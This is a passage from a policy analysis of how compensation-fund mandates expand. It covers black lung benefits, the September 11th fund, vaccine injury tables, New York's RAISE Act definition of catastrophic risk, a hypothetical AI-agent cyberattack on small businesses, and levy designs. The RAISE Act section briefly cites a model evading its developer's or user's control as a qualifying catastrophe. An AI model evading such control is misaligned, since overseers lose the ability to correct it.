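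A charter can require each claimant to fully prove what caused their loss, or it can presume the cause and leave the payer to disprove it. The filing deadline can run from the event or from the day a claimant discovers the harm, which matters greatly for diseases that develop slowly. The charter also has to say whether only the legislature can change these rules or an official can too.

These choices affect one another. A short list of diseases saves little money if most lung disease is presumed to come from mining, and a firm deadline has little effect if adding a disease to the list resets it.

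### Black lung benefits

Congress widened the definition of black lung before anyone had filed a claim. After an explosion killed 78 West Virginia miners in November 1968, both houses approved temporary payments for miners totally disabled by "complicated" pneumoconiosis, the advanced stage of the disease, which leaves large scars in the lungs. Prunty and Solomons (1989), in *The Federal Black Lung Program*, recount that the committee reconciling the two bills dropped the restriction to complicated cases. The 1969 Act covered total disability or death from any chronic dust disease of the lung caused by work in an underground coal mine.

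Congress acted because it believed that state workers' compensation schemes were failing sick miners. That may well have been true, but Prunty and Solomons quote the researcher Peter Barth as saying that nobody had seriously studied the question by 1969. Solomons had been the Labor Department's lawyer for the programme, and their article openly criticises it.

The 1969 Act contained three presumptions:

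- If a miner with ten years underground had pneumoconiosis, mining had caused it.
- If a miner with ten years underground died of a respiratory disease, pneumoconiosis was the cause of death.
- If a miner had complicated pneumoconiosis, the miner was totally disabled. Nobody could rebut this one.

The Social Security Administration turned down about half of the early claims. Many members of Congress thought this was far too many. Critics pointed out that coal regions lacked the equipment for some of the tests, and that widows often had no medical evidence of what had killed their husbands.

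Congress loosened the rules in 1972. It made surface miners and more kinds of dependant eligible, and barred officials from refusing a claim solely because an X-ray showed no disease. It also changed the definition of "totally disabled". Miners had previously had to be unable to do any substantial paid work, but now they only had to be unable to do work requiring skills like those they had used in mining. A former miner who could still run a shop might therefore qualify.

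The most important addition in 1972 was a presumption that pneumoconiosis had caused any totally disabling lung impairment in a miner with at least 15 years underground, even when the X-ray was negative. The government could rebut this only by showing that the miner did not have the disease or that the impairment did not come from mining.

To clear a backlog, the Social Security Administration then went further than the statute. It wrote an "interim presumption" under which ten years of mining and an X-ray showing simple pneumoconiosis were enough to establish total disability, though this early stage of the disease seldom disables anyone. The agency handled about 537,000 claims under this rule, and Prunty and Solomons could not find one reported case in which medical evidence had rebutted the presumption. By the end of 1977 the agency had paid almost $6 billion to 365,512 claimants, according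 to GAO's *Legislation Allows Black Lung Benefits To Be Awarded Without Adequate Evidence* (1980).

Further amendments, which became law in March 1978, extended the definition of pneumoconiosis to "respiratory and pulmonary impairments" arising from coal mine work, a phrase that can cover diseases with many other causes. If a miner had died and left no medical evidence, a sworn statement from the family could now establish the cause of death. The government could no longer ask its own experts to re-read most X-rays that a claimant's radiologist had found positive. The amendments also reopened every claim that officials had refused.

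GAO examined 200 of the refused claims that the Social Security Administration later approved, and judged the medical evidence inadequate in 88.5 per cent of them. In 78 cases the agency had relied on sworn statements alone to establish disability, and in 68 of these the person who signed the statement also received the money. The agency accepted descriptions such as "shortness of breath". One approved claim concerned a man who had died of a blocked coronary artery at 82, about 38 years after he was last known to have worked in a mine.

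The Labor Department, which had taken over newer claims, produced similar results. GAO's *Legislation Authorized Benefits Without Adequate Evidence Of Black Lung Or Disability* (1982) found inadequate medical evidence in 172 of 205 approved claims, or 84 per cent. Officials had approved 104 of those 172 on the basis of presumptions. They could have rebutted most of these presumptions, but their guidance did not say how much evidence they needed. Many told GAO that they ignored evidence against a claim.

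Both audits show that the programme could no longer distinguish the families Congress meant to help from others. They do not show that 84 or 88 per cent of recipients were healthy, because the auditors reviewed files and did not examine miners. Many recipients had real lung impairments. Requiring strict medical proof would have excluded some of the intended families, since a man who died in the 1950s was unlikely to have left a biopsy.

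The coal industry began paying just as the rules reached their loosest point. Until 1978, general taxes paid for most benefits. The new Black Lung Disability Trust Fund took over claims that no mining company could be held responsible for, including those of miners who had left the industry before 1970. A tax of 50 cents a ton on underground coal and 25 cents on surface coal, up to 2 per cent of the price, was supposed to cover the cost. By June 1981 the fund had paid out more than $2 billion, but the tax had raised only about $760 million, and the Treasury had lent most of the rest. GAO's *Black Lung Program* (1990) later found that about 90 per cent of the claims the Labor Department had approved by the end of 1988 came from the reopening and the two years after it.

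Congress tightened the rules in December 1981. It removed three of the five presumptions then in force, including the 15-year one, and restored the Labor Department's power to re-read X-rays. It also doubled the coal tax. But the stricter tests applied only to future claims, and by then about 487,000 miners and survivors had received some $11 billion.

In 2010, section 1556 of the Affordable Care Act, a law mainly about health insurance, restored the 15-year presumption by removing the exception for claims filed since 1982. The presumption applied to any claim filed after 1 January 2005 that was still open when the Act passed.

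Medical evidence since then has strengthened the case for restoring the presumption. Szymendera and colleagues report that the most severe form of the disease has returned to central Appalachia at rates not seen since the early 1970s, and that in 2017 researchers found what may be the largest cluster on record. Some of those miners had worked for less than 20 years. But the presumption remains expensive for the payer, because the programme also covers chronic obstructive pulmonary disease when mining caused it. Smoking accounted for 79 per cent of US deaths from that disease between 1997 and 2001. If a miner who smoked has worked underground for 15 years, the payer has to prove that mining was not responsible.

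The fund has never caught up with its early debts. According to GAO, it has borrowed from the Treasury almost every year since 1979. In 2008 Congress wrote off $6.4 billion of the fund's debt and refinanced another $6.5 billion, but by September 2024 the fund still owed $5.1 billion, as Insurance Business' *Fourth Circuit shifts black lung claim to trust fund* reports. In its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, the Department of Labor requests $115 million for benefits to miners and their families and about two and a half times as much, $291 million, for interest on past borrowing.

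Loose claims rules are only part of the explanation. Falling coal production has reduced tax revenue, and bankrupt mining companies have left the fund with about $865 million in estimated benefit costs, according to GAO. The fund also has to pay if the Labor Department names the wrong company as responsible for a claim and an appeal exposes the mistake, because the department cannot then substitute the right one. The programme is now fairly small. GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026) counts about 22,500 beneficiaries in fiscal year 2025, down from nearly 57,000 in 2004.

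### The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund

Congress created the September 11th fund 11 days after the attacks, in a law that also rescued the airlines. Families who claimed gave up most of their rights to sue. According to *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)* (Szymendera, 2024), the first rules covered only people who had been on one of the hijacked aircraft, or at a crash site during the attacks or in the "immediate aftermath". That period was the next 12 hours for most people and 96 hours for rescue workers.

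The fund stopped taking claims in December 2003 and finished its work in 2004. It received 7,403 claims and awarded $7.05 billion to 5,560 claimants, an average of nearly $1.3 million each. It was a rare example of a compensation fund that achieved its original purpose and then closed.

The deadline worked for claims over deaths and visible injuries on the day, but not for people who breathed in dust while clearing the ruins and fell ill years later. In 2011 Congress reopened the fund for these people and extended the period of eligible exposure from 96 hours to more than eight months, ending on 30 May 2002. It also capped total spending at $2.775 billion, whereas the first fund had no cap.

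The reopened fund used the disease list of the World Trade Center Health Program, which treats responders and local residents, instead of keeping its own. Anyone who could change that list could therefore also change what the fund paid for. The health programme's statute named no cancers, but it required the administrator to review the evidence on cancer periodically and to respond to petitions within fixed deadlines.

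Nine members of Congress petitioned in September 2011, citing higher cancer rates among firefighters. A year later the administrator added more than 60 types of cancer, including every rare cancer and any cancer in a person under 20. The administrator added prostate cancer in 2013, and Congress did not vote on either addition.

The administrator asked whether substances in the dust were associated with each cancer, but did not estimate how likely a given exposure was to cause it. A panel of scientists convened by GAO accepted this approach because data were scarce, but thought independent peer review would have improved it. The administrator replied that the legal deadlines had left no time for peer review.

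A second test limits who qualifies through the list. The health programme must find that the exposure was "substantially likely to be a significant factor" in the person's illness. Under its guidelines, this depends on how long the person was there and what they were doing. Someone who did search and rescue work at the site in the first four days needed at least four hours there, while someone who passed through Lower Manhattan, outside the dust cloud, needed 20. A drafter could copy this combination of a broad list of diseases and a minimum exposure.

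Congress extended the fund in 2015 and raised its spending cap to $7.375 billion, but claims kept coming. In February 2019 the special master, who runs the fund, announced that the money would run out. The fund would pay half the previous amount on claims already filed and only 30 per cent on later ones. In July Congress removed the cap, extended the filing deadline to October 2090 and promised whatever money was needed. The fund then paid the difference to people whose awards it had cut.

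The cap had therefore forced an open decision, but that decision could only go against keeping it, because the public cared more about sick firefighters than about a budget rule. The money also came from general taxes, so no industry had a reason to defend the cap.

By the end of 2025, the reopened fund had received over 105,000 claims and awarded more than $16.8 billion to over 71,000 people, according to the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The average award is about $240,000, less than a fifth of the original fund's average. New claims rose from about 700 a month in 2024 to 900 in 2025, partly because the fund looks for people who do not know they qualify. It estimates that more than 400,000 people were exposed to toxins in New York alone.

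Officials can also raise spending without changing the list of covered diseases, by changing how they calculate awards. In 2025 the special master increased the value placed on lost medical benefits from $2,400 a year to $7,654, and stopped requiring hearings for people who seek more than the standard $200,000 for complications of prostate cancer. Changes like these may only bring awards closer to real losses.

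Most of the fund's growth came from illnesses that nobody could have proved in 2003, which is a good reason to widen a mandate. Unlike black lung benefits, the fund still has an outer limit set by the date of the attacks, so no one who first came to Lower Manhattan after May 2002 can ever claim.

### The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program

Congress created the vaccine programme in 1986, when lawsuits over childhood vaccines were driving manufacturers out of the market. The programme began taking claims in 1988. It pays awards from a tax of 75 cents on each dose for every disease the dose protects against, so a dose of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25. People who believe that a covered vaccine has injured them must generally apply to the programme before suing the manufacturer.

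The programme uses an official table that pairs each vaccine with certain injuries and a period in which symptoms must begin. If a person's injury matches the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Anyone else can claim but has to prove that the vaccine caused the injury. Claimants normally have three years from the first symptom to file, and in most cases the effects must have lasted for more than six months.

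An injury table is easier to control than a presumption based on years of work, because each line lists one injury and one period. Claims that fit the table also move faster, while other claims can still be considered. The table's weak point is that the Secretary of Health and Human Services can add, remove or redefine injuries by regulation, after consulting an advisory commission and allowing at least 180 days for public comment.

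Secretaries have used this power both to narrow the table and to expand it. In 1995 the department removed one type of seizure disorder and tightened the definition of brain injury after studies cast doubt on a link with the whooping cough vaccine. In 2017 it added shoulder injuries, provided that the pain began within 48 hours of the injection and no other condition explained it. These injuries can happen when a needle goes in too high or too deep.

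Shoulder injuries soon made up about half of new claims. The programme had already been paying for many of these injuries case by case, but the 2017 change made the claims much easier to win. The addition of flu vaccines in 2005 had also contributed, by bringing millions of adults into the programme. The programme covers vaccines that the government recommends for routine use in children, once Congress taxes them, but it accepts claims from anyone who receives one.

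The programme's core purpose then came into dispute. In 2020 the department proposed removing shoulder injuries from the injury table, arguing that poor injection technique caused them and that the programme existed to compensate for the effects of vaccines themselves. It issued a final rule in January 2021, but the next administration withdrew the rule before it took effect. Both readings of the programme's purpose are defensible. These injuries would not have happened without vaccination, which is a reason to cover them. But the tax was meant to keep manufacturers in business, and poor injection technique is not a defect in their product.

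In July 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called the programme broken and promised to fix it. Kennedy has long maintained that vaccines cause autism. Large studies have found no such link, and the programme's judges rejected the claim in test cases in 2009 and 2010. If a secretary rewrote the table's definition of brain injury to include symptoms of autism, the presumption would apply to those claims despite this evidence, and the government would have to disprove each one. The consultation rules would slow such a change, but the secretary alone makes the final decision.

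### New York's definition of catastrophic risk

A drafter of an AI compensation fund would probably look first to existing AI laws for a definition of disaster. New York's RAISE Act, whose levy pays only for oversight, has a detailed one. As Davis Wright Tremaine set it out, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

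- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already publicly available in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

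The threshold has already changed once. The version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 used the term "critical harm" and required 100 or more victims or at least $1 billion in damage. The March 2026 amendments copied California's definition, as Cooley explains, which roughly halved the number of victims required. They also required the harm to come from a single incident, which makes it harder for harm that builds up over time to qualify.

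Very little money depended on this change under the Act itself, which uses the definition to set which dangers developers must assess and which events they must report. But if a compensation fund had used the same definition to decide whom to pay, its mandate would have expanded to cover an accident that injured 60 people, because legislators wanted New York's reporting rules to match California's. The September 11th fund began covering cancers in much the same way, through a list that belonged to another programme.

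### One cyberattack and many small losses

Suppose criminals use an AI agent to attack the booking software of clinics, garages and shops. Over nine days the agent steals money and destroys records at 400,000 small businesses, which lose $3,000 each on average, or $1.2 billion in total. Of this, $720 million is stolen money and destroyed property and $480 million is lost trade. Nobody dies. The table applies New York's definition to this case as if a compensation fund used that definition as its trigger.

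| What the definition requires | Facts of the attack | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | $720 million in property and $480 million in lost trade | Fails, unless lost trade counts as property |
| A single incident | The agent broke into three software suppliers on different days | Either one campaign or three incidents averaging $400 million |
| No meaningful human oversight | The criminals chose the suppliers and checked progress every evening | Disputed |
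| A material contribution by the model | The agent found the flaws, but the criminals had bought some of the passwords | Disputed, and hard to settle without the agent's records |
| No exclusion for public information | A website had already described one of the flaws | Probably met, since the agent acted on the information and did not merely repeat it |

The claim could fail on any of the first four points, even though an AI agent had plainly done great damage. The rule on human oversight is especially odd here, because victims would have to argue that the criminals who robbed them were not supervising the agent. The rule makes sense in a law about models that act on their own, but a garage owner loses the same $3,000 whether or not a criminal was watching the agent work.

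The $1 billion threshold causes a different problem, because it makes each victim's right to payment depend on everyone else's losses. The fund would pay the garage owner nothing if property losses came to $990 million, but would pay in full if they came to $1.01 billion. Nobody would know the total until someone had added up the losses of 400,000 businesses, and many of them might close while they waited.

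Such a sharp cut-off would give victims a strong reason to argue for a broad reading of the wording. If an administrator or a court decided that lost trade was a "loss of property", the total would rise from $720 million to $1.2 billion, and the fund would go from paying no one to facing 400,000 claims. The next group of victims could then cite the decision. Legislators would not have voted for the change, and each step would look like ordinary interpretation.

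The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, avoids some of these difficulties. It would make developers liable for catastrophic harm without proof of fault. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, and the harm can accumulate over 12 months rather than come from one event. Significant disruption of critical infrastructure also qualifies, with no minimum figure. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted autonomously, and victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue.

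Under this bill, it would no longer matter whether the attack was one incident or three, because a year's losses are added together. But if a fund adopted the same test, small, unrelated losses could also add up to the threshold. A model with hundreds of millions of users could play a part in a million ordinary frauds of just over $1,000 each, which together exceed $1 billion. The most popular models might meet the threshold every year, which would turn a catastrophe fund into a general fund for victims of online fraud. To count linked attacks together without including unrelated crimes, a drafter could require a common cause, such as the same attackers or the same flaw.

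### Proving what the AI did

Even if the attack meets the threshold, each business has to show that the attack caused its loss. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that claimants are at a persistent disadvantage in proving this, because AI systems are opaque and several companies may have built, adapted and deployed the system that caused the harm. The usual legal remedy is to shift some of the burden of proof to developers, for example by presuming that a system was defective.

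In the invented case, a presumption would probably save money. Suppose that another 60,000 businesses used the same software and lost records in those nine days for unrelated reasons. A rule that presumed the attack was to blame would pay them too, which would cost $180 million if they also lost $3,000 each. Examining all 460,000 claims individually, at $1,500 each, would avoid those mistaken payments but cost $690 million.

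For large claims, an investigation is well worth its cost, as when the fund spends $100,000 to check a hospital group's claim for $20 million. The presumption could therefore apply only to claims below a fixed amount, say $10,000, with ordinary proof required above it. This would also limit overpayment if the presumption turned out to be too generous.

The black lung record suggests two further safeguards. The charter should specify what evidence defeats the presumption, such as server records showing that a fault began before the attack, so that claims officers do not have to guess. The presumption should also rest on facts close to the harm. Using the affected software during those nine days is much better evidence of having been a victim than using AI products for ten years, the nearest equivalent of ten years in a mine.

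Any presumption about whether the attack harmed a business should also be separate from any presumption about which developer is responsible. The garage owner needs only the first to be paid. If the criminals had switched between two companies' models, the fund could pay victims promptly and settle the companies' shares afterwards. Paying first carries a risk, because the fund may not recover the money. The black lung fund bears the cost whenever officials pursue the wrong company. An AI fund would need a clear right to correct such a mistake and recover the money from the responsible company.

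### Wording that can change without drifting

A fund that borrows a definition from another law should specify which version it means. It could refer to catastrophic risk "as defined on 1 January 2027", for example. Later amendments to that law would then not change the fund's mandate unless legislators chose to change both. The drawback is that the two definitions may diverge, and companies may have to work with two meanings of the same term. This is a less serious problem than having the fund's liabilities change without anyone considering the effect.

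Unfamiliar harms are likely, so somebody needs the power to add to the list of covered losses. For both the vaccine table and the World Trade Center list, the same decision-maker decides both the scientific question and the spending. A charter could separate them. An expert panel would decide whether a new kind of loss meets a stated test of cause, with enough time for peer review, and would publish an estimate of how many people would qualify. Small additions could take effect automatically, while any addition expected to cost more than, say, 5 per cent of the fund's yearly payments would need a vote of the legislature. Detailed rules on which claims are admissible, like those of the international oil pollution funds, can settle many smaller questions without a change to the charter.

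Some people would have to wait for that vote, and a few might die first. The delay would be hardest to defend where the evidence is strong and the disease progresses quickly, as with some of the cancers after September 11th. Interim payments for urgent cases would help if the charter limits them to a fixed sum and does not treat them as a decision on the wider question.

The first version of the charter should also cover harm that appears late, before a deadline has excluded anyone. In the invented attack, criminals might keep patients' details and use them for fraud two years later. A deadline that runs from when the harm is discovered would protect those patients, and an outer limit of perhaps ten years would let the fund close its accounts for the attack, subject to any renewal date for the fund as a whole. The limit would have to be longer for physical illness, because some cancers take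 decades to appear.

Registration can make late claims easier to judge. The September 11th fund now struggles to establish who was in Lower Manhattan more than 20 years ago, and has asked employers, police departments and a pension scheme for old records. After an AI incident, an AI fund could invite everyone affected to register within a year, even if they had not yet lost anything. The fund would then have early records of who was exposed and an early estimate of how many claims might follow.

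## Setting the levy, its ceiling and the use of a surplus

A fund's charter has to specify how the fund raises money as well as what it pays for. A levy can charge a fixed rate on an activity, divide a budget among the payers, or collect nothing until a loss has occurred. The choice affects the mandate because it determines when money builds up and how much each new use of the fund costs the payers.

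### A fixed rate on an activity

The simplest levy multiplies a rate by an amount of activity:

*payment = rate × activity*

The US Nuclear Waste Fund began collecting money this way in 1983. Owners of nuclear power stations paid one-tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, and in return the federal government was supposed to have a permanent burial site for their used fuel by 1998. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so its owner owed about $7.9 million a year. The industry as a whole paid nearly $750 million a year, according to Power Magazine.

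A levy like this is easy to predict, and it charges the most to whoever produces the most waste. But the formula doesn't include the cost of burying the fuel. The government spent about $7.5 billion on its first planned burial site, chiefly at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and then abandoned the project, while reactor owners kept paying the levy because their reactors were still running.

As a safeguard, the law required the Secretary of Energy to determine every year whether the fee was too high or too low. When the department stopped doing this properly, power companies and state regulators sued. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ordered a new assessment. The department replied that the fund might end up anywhere between a $2 trillion deficit and a $4.9 trillion surplus, and that it therefore could not say whether the fee was right. In *National Association of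 Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy* (2013), the court called this range "absolutely useless" and told the secretary to propose a fee of zero to Congress.

The government had objected that stopping the fee would pass the cost of disposal to future electricity customers. The D.C. Circuit accepted that this could happen, but replied that any change to the fee shifts costs between generations. It also said that the power companies would still have to pay for disposal eventually. Payments could resume once the government had revived Yucca Mountain or Congress had passed another plan, if a proper assessment then showed that the fund needed more money. Collection stopped in May 2014, according to Earth Track's *Nuclear Waste Fund*.

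The balance has kept growing without the fee:

*next year's balance = this year's balance + levy + interest − spending*

The US Nuclear Waste Fund earned $1.95 billion in interest and other investment income in fiscal year 2025, about 89 times the $22 million that the waste programme spent, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. Since 1983, nuclear generators have paid in $21.8 billion and investments have added $37.3 billion. Taxpayers have contributed $3.8 billion for waste from the weapons programme. The balance stood at $51.4 billion in September 2025.

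This money has led to little mandate expansion. The fund's purpose is still nuclear waste, and the payers had a legal test they could enforce. The example shows that a fixed-rate levy can keep raising money after the work has stopped. It is also unclear whether the $51.4 billion is a surplus, because nobody knows what a burial site will cost.

A fixed levy rate gives some protection against mandate expansion because adding a new purpose does not raise more money. Its supporters have to take money from an existing use or persuade the legislature to raise the rate. The protection disappears if the taxed activity grows faster than the need for the money, as happened with the German water tax that lost its earmark. AI could produce the same problem quickly. Suppose a levy on computing raises $20 million in its first year, which is what a safety research programme needs. If computing doubles every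 year and the programme's needs stay the same, the levy will raise $320 million in its fifth year, leaving legislators with $300 million to allocate to something else.

A charter can limit this by copying the annual review of the waste fee and adding a consequence. It could, for example, halve the rate if the administrator has not published a credible estimate of costs within a year of the deadline, so that payers would not need two lawsuits to get an answer. Cutting the rate to zero would be riskier, because the administrator might be late for good reasons and the danger would still exist.

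### A share of a budget

A levy can instead start from what the fund expects to spend. The US Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telecommunications, recalculates its rate every quarter:

*rate = the fund's projected costs ÷ all payers' projected revenue*

*payment = rate × the payer's own revenue*

If the fund needs 25 per cent of the carriers' combined revenue, a carrier with $100 million in revenue owes $25 million. The carrier can pass this charge on to its customers, and most Americans can find it on their phone bills.

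Under this formula, a fund does not build up a large surplus, because if it collects too much in one quarter, it collects less in the next. But the formula also removes the need to find money for a new use. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves another kind of subsidy, the cost goes into the top of the fraction and the rate adjusts to cover it.

Before 1996, universal service mostly meant affordable telephone calls. Congress then created the present Universal Service Fund and explicitly included schools, libraries and rural health care alongside rural and low-income customers. These uses are therefore part of the fund's core purpose, but support for broadband came later, through interpretation of the statute. In 1996 the FCC was still debating whether to subsidise touch-tone telephones, but in 2011 it rewrote its goals to include internet access across the country. The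 statute allowed for some change of this kind by defining universal service as an "evolving level" of service. The fund still takes its money from voice calls, although it now supports broadband much more than telephone service, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected at 37.6% in 2026* (2025).

The rate, which the FCC calls the contribution factor, has risen more than tenfold. The recent figures below come from *Contribution Factors*, published by USAC, the non-profit company that runs the fund. USAC (2026) announced the latest in September.

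| Period | Contribution factor |
|---|---|
| 1998 | Under 4% |
| First quarter of 2022 | 25.2% |
| First quarter of 2023 | 32.6% |
| First quarter of 2024 | 34.6% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 36.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 37.6% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 38.8% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 42.0% |

Most of the recent increase comes from people spending less on the long-distance calls and other services that the levy covers, rather than from a widening mandate. Revenue from these services has fallen by more than 47 per cent since late 2015, according to a news report on longform.social. It continued to fall in 2026, from $7.60 billion in the first quarter (tlp.law, *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q1 Contribution Factor*, 2025) to $7.22 billion in the third (tlp.law, *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q3 Contribution Factor*, 2026).

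When calculating the rate, the FCC subtracts the contributions themselves from revenue, because carriers collect them from customers and report them as income. On that basis, these figures imply that the fund needed about $2.06 billion in the first quarter and $2.0 billion in the third. Its costs fell, but the rate still reached what was then a record. If revenue had stayed at its 2015 level of about $14 billion a quarter, the same $2.0 billion would have required a rate of only about 17 per cent.

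When the base shrinks, there is pressure to find new payers. The FCC has already extended the levy to prepaid calling cards and internet-based calls. Trade groups have suggested adding broadband providers and large technology companies, and the FCC's chairman favours adding the technology companies. A levy on AI developers could have the opposite problem, because their revenue is growing. The rate of a budget-share levy could then fall every year even if the budget doubled, so payers should watch the fund's total spending as well as the rate.

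### The Supreme Court on levies without a number

Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, argued that the contributions were taxes and that Congress must set a rate or a maximum for any tax it lets an agency collect. Six of the nine US Supreme Court justices rejected this argument in *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers' Research et al* (2025).

Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion relied on the statute's instruction that the FCC collect "sufficient" funds for its universal service programmes, which she read as setting both a minimum and a maximum. Someone asked to order sufficient food for five people would not be following the instruction if they ordered 500 pizzas.

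This reading only helps if the law also makes clear what the money has to be sufficient for, and the majority found that it does. The statute names the groups that can benefit and limits the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and already used by a substantial majority of households. Kagan added that a numerical cap would not necessarily be a better limit, since Congress could satisfy Consumers' Research by letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, which would not restrain the agency.

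Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the three dissenters, thought the criteria were far too loose to act as a ceiling. The FCC had long held that it must consider every criterion but that a service did not have to meet them all. Gorsuch thought such a law would not stop the agency from buying satellite internet equipment for every hunting cabin in rural America.

The two sides also disagreed about how much the fund had grown. Gorsuch compared 2024 with 1998 and found that spending had nearly doubled after inflation. Kagan started from 1999, because some of the programmes were only starting in 1998, and found that the amount charged to carriers had risen from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars, or about 14 per cent. For judging mandate expansion, 1999 is the fairer starting point, since Congress had already approved the programmes then starting. But the total can stay steady while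 what the money buys changes a great deal. FCC rules also cap spending on some programmes, so the statute's wording is not the only reason growth was limited.

The payers lost the case, but the ruling made the mandate stricter. To uphold the levy, the majority ruled that a service must meet each of the criteria, a requirement that future challengers can enforce. It did not decide whether separate provisions on "advanced" and "additional" services for schools, libraries and health care providers are limited enough.

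When a levy has no stated figure, only its purpose clause limits the amount. New York's assessment on AI developers is an example, since it covers whatever it costs to administer the RAISE Act. The Supreme Court's decision suggests that such a levy can be lawful at the federal level, but a legislature may still want a tighter limit. It could require the office to publish a budget before sending each bill, and it could set a maximum that rises with inflation and otherwise only by a vote. The maximum has to be close to the expected cost. If the office needs $12 million, a ceiling of $15 million would force a discussion before its work grew by much, whereas a ceiling of $200 million would, like the $5 trillion limit, be too high to constrain it.

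### A levy after the event

The Price-Anderson system, which pays for nuclear accidents in the United States, leaves most of the money with the payers until an accident happens. Each reactor site carries $500 million of ordinary insurance. If the damage is greater, every reactor operator in the country owes an equal payment for each of its reactors, up to a cap:

*payment per reactor = (damage − $500 million) ÷ number of reactors, up to the cap*

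The cap is about $158 million per reactor, of which an operator pays at most about $25 million per reactor in a single year. With 95 reactors, an accident causing $5 billion of damage would cost the industry $4.5 billion beyond the insurance, or about $47 million per reactor, spread over two years. The insurance and the capped payments together come to about $15.5 billion, and a 5 per cent surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. If an accident caused $20 billion of damage, Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers should cover the rest.

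As in Friedman's plan for AI companies, there is little money on hand to divert. A legislator who wanted to spend the $15 billion on something else would have to bill the operators, who would certainly object. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which was well within the ordinary insurance coverage, and operators have never had to make the shared payments.

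The ceiling on the shared payments has risen without any change in their purpose, which has made a narrow promise more credible. The cap was $5 million per reactor when Congress introduced the payments in 1975. Congress raised it to $63 million in 1988, and later increases and inflation adjustments brought it to its present level.

Price-Anderson also limits what victims can recover. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cap on liability does not reduce the damage an accident can do. The cap therefore protects the industry as well as the fund, and leaves the public to bear the largest losses.

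The international oil pollution funds also use this kind of levy after large spills. Its main weakness is that it depends on the payers having money when the bill arrives. US nuclear operators must show their regulator that they could pay a year's instalment, and most sell electricity that customers will still need after an accident. Even so, a bad enough accident could hurt them all. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors.

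### Five developers and one shock

An after-the-event levy on AI developers would have far fewer payers. Suppose five developers each promise to pay up to $10 billion towards the cost of a catastrophe caused by a sixth, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being insolvent when payment is due. On average, the levy would collect 95 per cent of what the developers owe.

This average covers two very different situations. The chance that all five developers will be insolvent at once is about three in ten million if they fail independently, but one in 20 if a single shock would bankrupt them all. Victims would receive nothing from the levy if that shock occurred. The second case is closer to what might happen in an AI catastrophe. Customers could stop using every similar model until someone found the fault, governments could halt training, and investors might refuse to lend to any developer.

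The levy could fail even if only some of the developers went bankrupt. If victims were owed $40 billion, each of the five developers would have to pay $8 billion. If the shock left two of them insolvent, the other three would each owe more than $13 billion, which is above the $10 billion cap. They would pay $30 billion in total, leaving the victims $10 billion short. Removing the cap could push a third developer into bankruptcy.

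Customers' reliance on a few companies' models makes the problem worse. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three companies' models account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, so a single defect could cause losses across the economy. In their worst case, a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars, partly because insurers would suddenly withdraw cover.

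One response is to require developers to buy insurance. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that victims would receive more if the law capped liability well above that limit and made insurance compulsory than if liability were unlimited. Compulsory insurance would also replace a vague future cost with a definite present one, which matters because the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger.

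Insurance moves the solvency problem to the insurers without removing it. Trout and colleagues think that cover for individual businesses could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if the insurance industry cooperates. That would still be a small part of a $100 billion loss. For the largest risks, they suggest arrangements such as a mutual insurer for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds and government support.

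Catastrophe bonds are especially useful for protecting a mandate. Investors put up money in advance, earn interest on it, and lose some or all of it if a defined catastrophe happens. The money is available even if every AI developer is bankrupt. Because it belongs to the investors unless the catastrophe happens, a legislature cannot easily mistake it for a surplus. The drawbacks are the cost of the interest and the need for a trigger that investors can understand, since such a trigger may not match victims' losses.

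A charter could combine these methods. For a loss of $40 billion, insurance might pay the first $5 billion, catastrophe bonds the next $5 billion, and an after-the-event levy up to $20 billion more. The Treasury could lend the remaining $10 billion and have developers repay it over several years. The loan would protect victims but expose taxpayers if the developers never recovered financially, as happened with the coal tax and the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund. The charter should therefore specify how much the Treasury can lend and which future developers will repay it.

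### The Pension Protection Fund's reserves

Britain's Pension Protection Fund is a compensation fund that turned out to have more money than it needs. Since 2005 it has protected people whose employers go bankrupt without enough money in their pension schemes. People who have already reached their scheme's pension age generally receive their full pension, and most others receive 90 per cent. The fund gets its money from a levy on pension schemes that promise a set income, from the assets of the schemes it takes over, and from investments.

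By March 2025 the fund had reserves of about £14.1 billion beyond the expected cost of its existing commitments. It had already cut the levy from £620 million in 2020/21 to £100 million in 2024/25, and it planned to charge £45 million for 2025/26.

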